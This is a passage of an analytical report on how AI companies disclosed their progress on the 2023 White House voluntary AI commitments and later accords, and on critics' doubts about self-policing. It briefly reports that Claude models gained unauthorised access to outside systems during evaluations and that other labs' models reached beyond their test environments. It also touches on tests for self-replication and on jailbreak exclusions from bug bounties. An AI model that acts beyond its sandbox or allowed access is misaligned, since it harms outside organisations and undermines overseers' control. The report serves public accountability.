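| Stability AI | Not asked | No answer in the article | Answered by theme, with nothing on model weights |
| Palantir | Not asked | No answer in the article | Answered on all eight, but said most were meant for other kinds of company |
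| Nvidia | Not asked | Stood by the commitments | No published exchange |
| Scale AI | Not asked | Stood by the commitments | No published exchange |
| Salesforce | Not asked | General statement | No published exchange |
| Cohere | Not asked | No answer in the article | No published exchange |
| Apple | Had not yet signed | No answer in the article | No published exchange |

No company in the table refused every time, and several answered in some rounds but not others. Whether a company answered probably depended on who asked, when they asked, and which employee received the message.

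#### What the replies contained

Inflection, which had refused in July, sent one of the frankest replies. It said it had no formal watermarking system yet and was still "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. The lack of outside evaluation is the more serious gap, because commitment 1 requires it and Inflection had signed 18 months earlier. But in the same answer, Inflection wrote that "independent audits" already informed its safety work, without naming any. It also did not say whether it had released any model powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

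Inflection was unusually specific about model weights. It encrypted them in storage and in transit, and only staff who had passed additional background checks could handle them. In Amazon's answer on security, Schrantz described how the company encrypts customers' data and lets them connect privately to its models, but did not mention how it protects its own weights. Amazon's July 2024 progress update had also omitted this.

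OpenAI's email omitted facts needed to judge two of the commitments. It gave the range of the company's bug bounty rewards but did not mention jailbreaks, which the programme's terms had excluded the previous July. OpenAI also said it had published a report on its image generator DALL·E 3 before releasing the model. For GPT-4o, it gave only the report's date, August 2024, and did not say that the model had launched in May.

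When asked whether it specifically tests for self-replication, Meta said no. Google listed early evaluations of "self-proliferation", a model's ability to spread copies of itself, among its research on societal risks. Google did not say in the email which models it had tested or how they had performed.

Palantir said that its business does not focus on developing foundation models, which most of the commitments were written to address. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the version Palantir signed, makes allowance for a company's role, so this is a fair point. Instead of describing red-teaming, Palantir attached a guide to testing software built on language models. One example in the guide is a tool that summarizes patients' records for nurses changing shifts. Palantir listed the kinds of error it would track, such as missing information, but gave no error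 rates for the tool, which was still in development.

Stability AI disclosed that it had set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after signing the commitments. Before the company answered, its representative asked Ahmed for a call to provide "some off record context", and the emails show that they spoke. The center may therefore know more about Stability AI than it could publish.

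Microsoft's reply covered only the election accord, although Ahmed had asked about both agreements. Matthew Masterson, who replied for Microsoft, had earlier proposed a call to discuss what would be appropriate to provide, so the two sides may have agreed on a narrower answer.

Ahmed told Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI in messages that the center had found no earlier material on their White House commitments. All three companies gave an account when asked directly.

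#### How the center treated silence

Ahmed had told companies that the Brennan Center would analyse their progress on both agreements. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, published on 13 February 2025, rates only their progress on the election accord, so their replies about the White House commitments went ungraded.

The report compares the companies' December replies to the center with their letters to Senator Mark Warner, who had written to the accord's signatories in May 2024, and their updates for the accord's website that September. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half answered the center or sent an update to the website. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the accord's eight promises. Many answers were too vague to assess. Stability AI, for example, cited its membership of an industry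 group on content authenticity without describing anything it had contributed.

Adobe, Anthropic, IBM and Meta did not answer a policy institute's email in December. They had all answered Senator Warner's letter, so their silence did not reflect a general refusal to discuss the accord.

The Brennan Center's ratings measure reporting more than conduct. The center accepted what companies wrote without checking it, and gave its lowest rating, "Commitment not met or no information provided", whenever a company was silent. The center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) attributes 65.5% of these ratings to missing reports and the other 34.5% to promises that companies skipped in the reports they sent. By that count, all of the lowest ratings came from missing information, and none required evidence that a company had failed to act.

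The Brennan Center rated Amazon's promise to detect deceptive election content as met based on the company's letter to Warner, but as not met based on its January email, which did not discuss the subject. The ratings could have differed even if Amazon had changed nothing in between. The center partly corrected for this by using each company's best rating from the three rounds as its final score.

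The accord's signatories had promised to be transparent with the public about their work on deceptive election content. The White House commitments contain no such promise about a company's general progress, so not answering was a more direct failing under the accord.

### Which questions secrecy could excuse

Companies rarely explained why they had not answered. Security is the most obvious justification, and it is strongest for model weights. A thief would benefit from knowing where a company stores its unreleased models, which employees can open them and how it watches for unusual copying. But a company can safely say that it has a programme to detect insider threats, or that outsiders have tested its defences. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that it used internal and external penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Inflection's answer about encryption and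 background checks also contained little that would help an attacker.

Security is also a reason to withhold some red-teaming results. If a prompt gets a model to explain how to spread a pathogen, publishing the prompt could help someone do so, and commitment 6 allows companies to withhold such findings. The exception does not cover the list of risks a company tested for, or most results on bias. Companies therefore have less reason to refuse Fergusson's question about what they test for than his question about results. Meta answered part of the question about what it tests for in one sentence.

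Schrantz wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies on ways to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but she did not name them. A contract may have prevented her from naming them, to protect their confidentiality.

Neither reason explains why companies declined to answer FedScoop's question about whether they still stood by the commitments. Political caution is a more likely explanation, because Trump had vowed to repeal Biden's executive order and companies did not yet know what his administration would want from them. Legal caution may also have contributed, since a company that publicly renews a promise gives the Federal Trade Commission a clearer statement to hold it to.

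Some companies failed to answer the Brennan Center for ordinary reasons. Ahmed's request set a deadline of "Monday, January 16th", but the 16th was a Thursday, and at least four companies wrote back to ask which day he meant. Amazon blamed its delay on staff absences and answered on 28 January, 12 days late. A company that was short-staffed over the holidays could easily have missed the request.

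None of the seven companies that wrote to the Brennan Center listed which of its releases were powerful enough to fall under the model-specific promises in the White House text. Secrecy does not excuse this basic omission, because the list would not help a thief or expose a partner, and the models were already on sale. Without the list, an outsider cannot tell how many red-teaming exercises or public reports a company had promised.

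## What did critics say was missing?

Many of the critics' objections were to the commitments themselves, so full answers from every company would not have resolved those objections. They thought the commitments left out important subjects, required too little disclosure and let companies judge their own work. Some also doubted that the commitments had changed what companies did.

### Subjects outside the eight promises

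Heikkilä wrote in MIT Technology Review that the commitments do not address consumer protection, nonconsensual deepfakes, data and copyright, or the environmental footprint of AI models.

Two of the commitments touch on these subjects but don't address the harm. Under commitment 5, companies mark the pictures their systems generate so that people can find out a machine made them. But a fake nude picture can humiliate the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake. Commitment 8 supports AI for fighting climate change, but a company can build such a tool while its own data centres use more electricity every year.

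Copyright may be missing from the commitments because companies would not have agreed to much on it. OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords that it would be "impossible" to train AI models without copyrighted material, according to a July 2024 report by Hickok's Center for AI and Digital Policy. A company with this view was unlikely to volunteer to avoid such material. The report is an annex to *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), by a former Meta employee who spoke to a Senate subcommittee that September.

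Ordinary law, including consumer protection law, still applies to AI companies, so a defender of the commitments could argue that they need not cover every harm. But enforcement was slow. In March 2023 Hickok's center complained to the FTC that OpenAI had released GPT-4 without sufficient safeguards, and asked the agency to halt the commercial release of new GPT models until those safeguards existed. In July, the month of the first signing, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating. A year later the center was still waiting for a judgment or settlement.

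Deepfakes received the most direct response. On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced voluntary pledges on AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signatories of the 2023 commitments, promised to source their training data responsibly and guard it against abusive images, to stress-test their models for such output during development, and to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages on a large scale, made only the promise about sourcing data.

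Wang and colleagues found that these pledges followed some of their recommendations for better commitments. For example, the announcement tailors the promises to each organisation, so Common Crawl did not have to promise to test models it doesn't build. But the phrase "when appropriate" lets each developer decide when to remove nude images. The announcement mentions Google and Meta only for measures on their platforms, such as Meta's removal of about 63,000 Instagram accounts used to attempt sexual extortion for money. It does not mention Stability AI, which makes image generators. All three companies had accepted Thorn's principles that April, but those principles concern children.

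The pledges also do little about models that people have already downloaded. An IEEE Spectrum article annexed to Harris's testimony describes Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator downloaded more than 6 million times in one month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The article welcomed the model's disappearance from Hugging Face, but another site, Civitai, still offered it, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

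The 19th (2024), a US news outlet, observed in its coverage of the September pledges that AI safety research tends to devote more resources to hypothetical threats, such as human extinction, than to visible harms, such as image-based sexual abuse. Commitment 1 gives this complaint some support because it names biological weapons and models that copy themselves but not sexual images, although it does include bias.

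The other three subjects received narrower attention from the US government. In its October 2024 fact sheet, the White House listed a rule requiring AI used to value homes to be fair and free of conflicts of interest. It also listed guidance on patents for inventions made with AI and funding for research, including work on energy-efficient models. The rule protects home buyers and sellers but not chatbot users. The patent guidance does not settle whether a company may train on a novel without its author's permission, and the research funding does not reveal how much energy a company's models use.

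### What companies did not have to publish

Even a careful model card would omit some of what Hickok wanted companies to disclose. A company usually writes the card around the time of launch, so it cannot cover problems that appear after millions of people start using the model. Companies also rarely state in the card who inside the company could have delayed the launch, which mattered in the dispute over GPT-4o.

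Hickok also wanted companies to reveal their financial ties, which affect how much outsiders can trust companies to check each other. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and both helped found the Frontier Model Forum. An investor may hesitate to publicise a flaw in a product it hopes to profit from, and readers can allow for that only if they know about the investment.

Companies can fairly answer that they never promised to publish most of this. Wang and colleagues accepted that security could justify withholding some information, and that a company may lack the authority to release what it has shared with a government or another company. But they argued that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Even for the protection of model weights, at least one company had given public evidence for each practice they looked for. Only Anthropic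 indicated that it had a programme against insider threats, and it is hard to see what its rivals would lose by confirming that they had one too.

That argument is convincing for a statement that a safeguard exists, but less so for Hickok's request about training processes, because a detailed account could help competitors copy a model. The undisclosed red-teaming results fall in between, since a company can publish failure rates without the prompts.

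Governments have since gained access to more of this information than the public has. According to the White House, the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that developers of powerful models report to it every quarter, but four months later President Trump revoked the executive order behind that reporting. Under the European Union's more durable AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must publish a summary of their training content and document energy use. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act meets part of Hickok's request on training data, but the energy figures and incident reports go to regulators rather than the public.

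Some companies have announced incidents themselves, which is the kind of information Hickok had asked for. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Outsiders cannot tell from such announcements how many incidents a company did not disclose.

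### Who checks the companies

In July 2023, Nonnecke told Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". MIT Technology Review printed the same complaint from her a year later. She also contrasted the voluntary American approach with the comprehensive law that the EU was about to pass, and saw recent cuts to trust and safety teams as another reason for scepticism.

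She was right that the companies had helped with the terms. Officials drew them up in consultation with technology leaders, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article about the first signing. Consultation was sensible, because officials needed to know what was feasible and the companies could refuse to sign. But by the first anniversary, the companies were also supplying most of the evidence about their own conduct.

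Chris Painter of METR, the nonprofit that had examined Claude 3.5, told Transformer that society could not rely on voluntary testing alone indefinitely and would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". METR could gain work from such a requirement. It also knew the limits of voluntary access from experience, because Anthropic had been free to refuse METR access.

If an outside tester found that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, a company under a voluntary arrangement could dispute the finding, keep it confidential and launch on schedule. An assessment backed by enforcement powers might let the tester insist on seeing the final version of the model, and let a regulator delay the launch until the company had fixed the problem. Painter did not specify which powers he had in mind.

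Nonnecke's own prediction that good audit standards would take years to develop is the best argument for patience. A mandatory audit under poor standards could certify an unsafe product. Voluntary tests let evaluators practise in the meantime, which is consistent with Painter's word "eventually".

Within weeks of the anniversary reviews, the US AI Safety Institute took a first step that partly addressed this criticism by reaching testing agreements with two developers, which Wang and colleagues identify as OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute could examine the models directly instead of relying on a company's summary. But the agreements were voluntary and covered only two of the 16 signatories.

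#### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, comes closer to what the critics wanted. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. A board committee oversees the process and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

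An outside auditor fills a gap that Nonnecke and MIT Technology Review both identified. But the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The participating companies will meet to set standards and best practices, so they will still decide much of what they are judged on. The auditor will check whether a company's controls work as intended, which means a company with undemanding controls could pass.

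The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public will depend on the company to publish the findings. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. Legislation has more of the force that Painter wanted. Illinois adopted an AI audit law in July 2026, and the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their developers.

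### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Bommasani's doubt about whether the commitments caused companies' actions is the hardest criticism to answer. Observers suspected from the beginning that companies had promised what they were already doing. In *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* raised the same suspicion about most of the commitments.

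OpenAI's reports on its models show the difficulty. The March 2023 complaint by Hickok's center quoted OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged dangers including disinformation, the spread of weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI was therefore publishing the risks of a major model at least four months before it made commitment 6. Its later system card for GPT-4o continued this practice, but took longer to appear after the model's release than the GPT-4 report, which was public the same month GPT-4 was released.

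The Frontier Model Forum looks like better evidence of influence, but its timing doesn't show that the commitments led to it. Ee and O'Brien record that its founders launched it five days after the signing. Companies are unlikely to conceive, negotiate and announce a joint organisation that quickly, so they probably began planning it before the signing, while talks on the commitments were under way. Officials may have encouraged the companies to create a forum, or the companies may have accepted commitment 2 because they already planned one. Pressure from lawmakers and the public could also have produced both the forum and the commitment.

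Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, ten months after promising to establish or join such a body, but even that longer gap doesn't show whether the promise led them to join. Companies made a separate set of safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul that same month. Amazon and Meta could have joined because of either promise, or because they wanted to be in the same group as their main competitors.

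In Wang and colleagues' study, companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed that September averaged under 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's businesses suited the commitments better. Signing two months earlier is a poor explanation for the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI from the second group, which fits the researchers' explanation.

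A company could show that the commitments influenced it by publishing a plan or budget from before the signing and pointing out what it changed afterwards. An outsider could compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, though few non-signatories develop frontier models. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories report after six months on what they had done for each commitment, partly to show whether their conduct had changed.

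Later agreements have not solved this problem. The White House's September 2024 announcement on sexual images listed new pledges alongside existing practices. It said that Google "continues to take actions" and that Meta "continues to prohibit" promotion of apps that generate abusive images. The 2026 accord provides for audits of a company's controls, but an audit could show that the controls work without showing why the company adopted them.

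### Can a promise survive competition?

A promise that only records what a company already does may still be useful, because a public commitment to test its models may make the tests harder to drop when a rival launches first. Harris rejected this hope in his testimony on 17 September 2024, telling senators that voluntary self-regulation was "a myth" and that the White House commitments were positive steps but not enough.

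Harris, who had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, argued that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one takes its place. His main example was Facebook's decision in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. He said that TikTok filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win users back with the kind of video they had once tried to reduce.

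The Facebook example is weaker evidence against the White House commitments than against companies acting alone. Facebook limited itself while its rival did not, whereas most of the leading American developers made the same promises to the White House. If all of them test carefully, none falls behind the others by doing so. But this only works if each company trusts its rivals to keep their word, and the commitments gave them no way to check. The compressed testing of GPT-4o suggests that a launch date could still put pressure on safety work at a company that had signed.

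Harris also said that trust and safety teams had shrunk dramatically across the industry in two years, and that his own former teams no longer existed. Commitment 7 includes a general promise to empower such teams. Wang and colleagues found enough public evidence to credit only Google and Inflection with doing so. Their result does not prove that the other companies cut staff, because they counted a lack of public documentation against a company.

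Harris also argued that AI companies do not trust themselves, since most of their chief executives had called for regulation. An annex quotes Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and several others. But executives can want regulation for other reasons, such as binding competitors or influencing the rules. IBM's Arvind Krishna, for instance, supported regulation as long as it was "light touch". Harris recognised this problem, warning that company lobbyists often arrive late in the process and change "shalls" to "mays". He wanted Congress to make companies liable for their products and to require provenance data that is hard to remove. The provenance requirement would turn part of commitment 5 into law.

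### A trial before legislation

Supporters of the commitments mostly agreed that laws should follow, but valued the commitments because companies could start on them at once. Several people told Transformer that they had been a good first step, faster and more flexible than legislation, and had let policymakers see prototypes of policies in use. O'Brien and Miller, in an Associated Press report on the first signing, had also described them as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress.

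The evidence supports the claim about speed. The administration got its first signatures about eleven weeks after the President met the chief executives in May 2023. The FTC, by contrast, still had not finished an investigation a year after newspapers reported it, and in July 2024 the United States still had no binding federal rules to make companies keep their commitments.

Wang and colleagues also note advantages of voluntary measures, which let companies try different approaches, aim for more than avoiding legal risk, and use similar methods in countries with different laws. For example, a 2023 law on bug bounties might have copied the usual design of the time, which excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI would have had less reason to try its later contest for biological and chemical risks.

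Companies tried different kinds of testing, bounties and watermarks, but they had no duty to report which ones worked. Lawmakers can learn from such trials only if somebody records the results. Amazon's Shannon Kellogg said the commitments had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad, according to Transformer. The commitments gave governments a shared list of topics, but much less evidence about how strict a testing rule should be or what it would cost.

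In the July 2023 CNAS commentary, Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step, provided binding regulation followed. Ee and O’Brien were unsure whether the promises would help or block such regulation. In the September 2026 accord, the White House and six companies still treated legislation as a later possibility: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).
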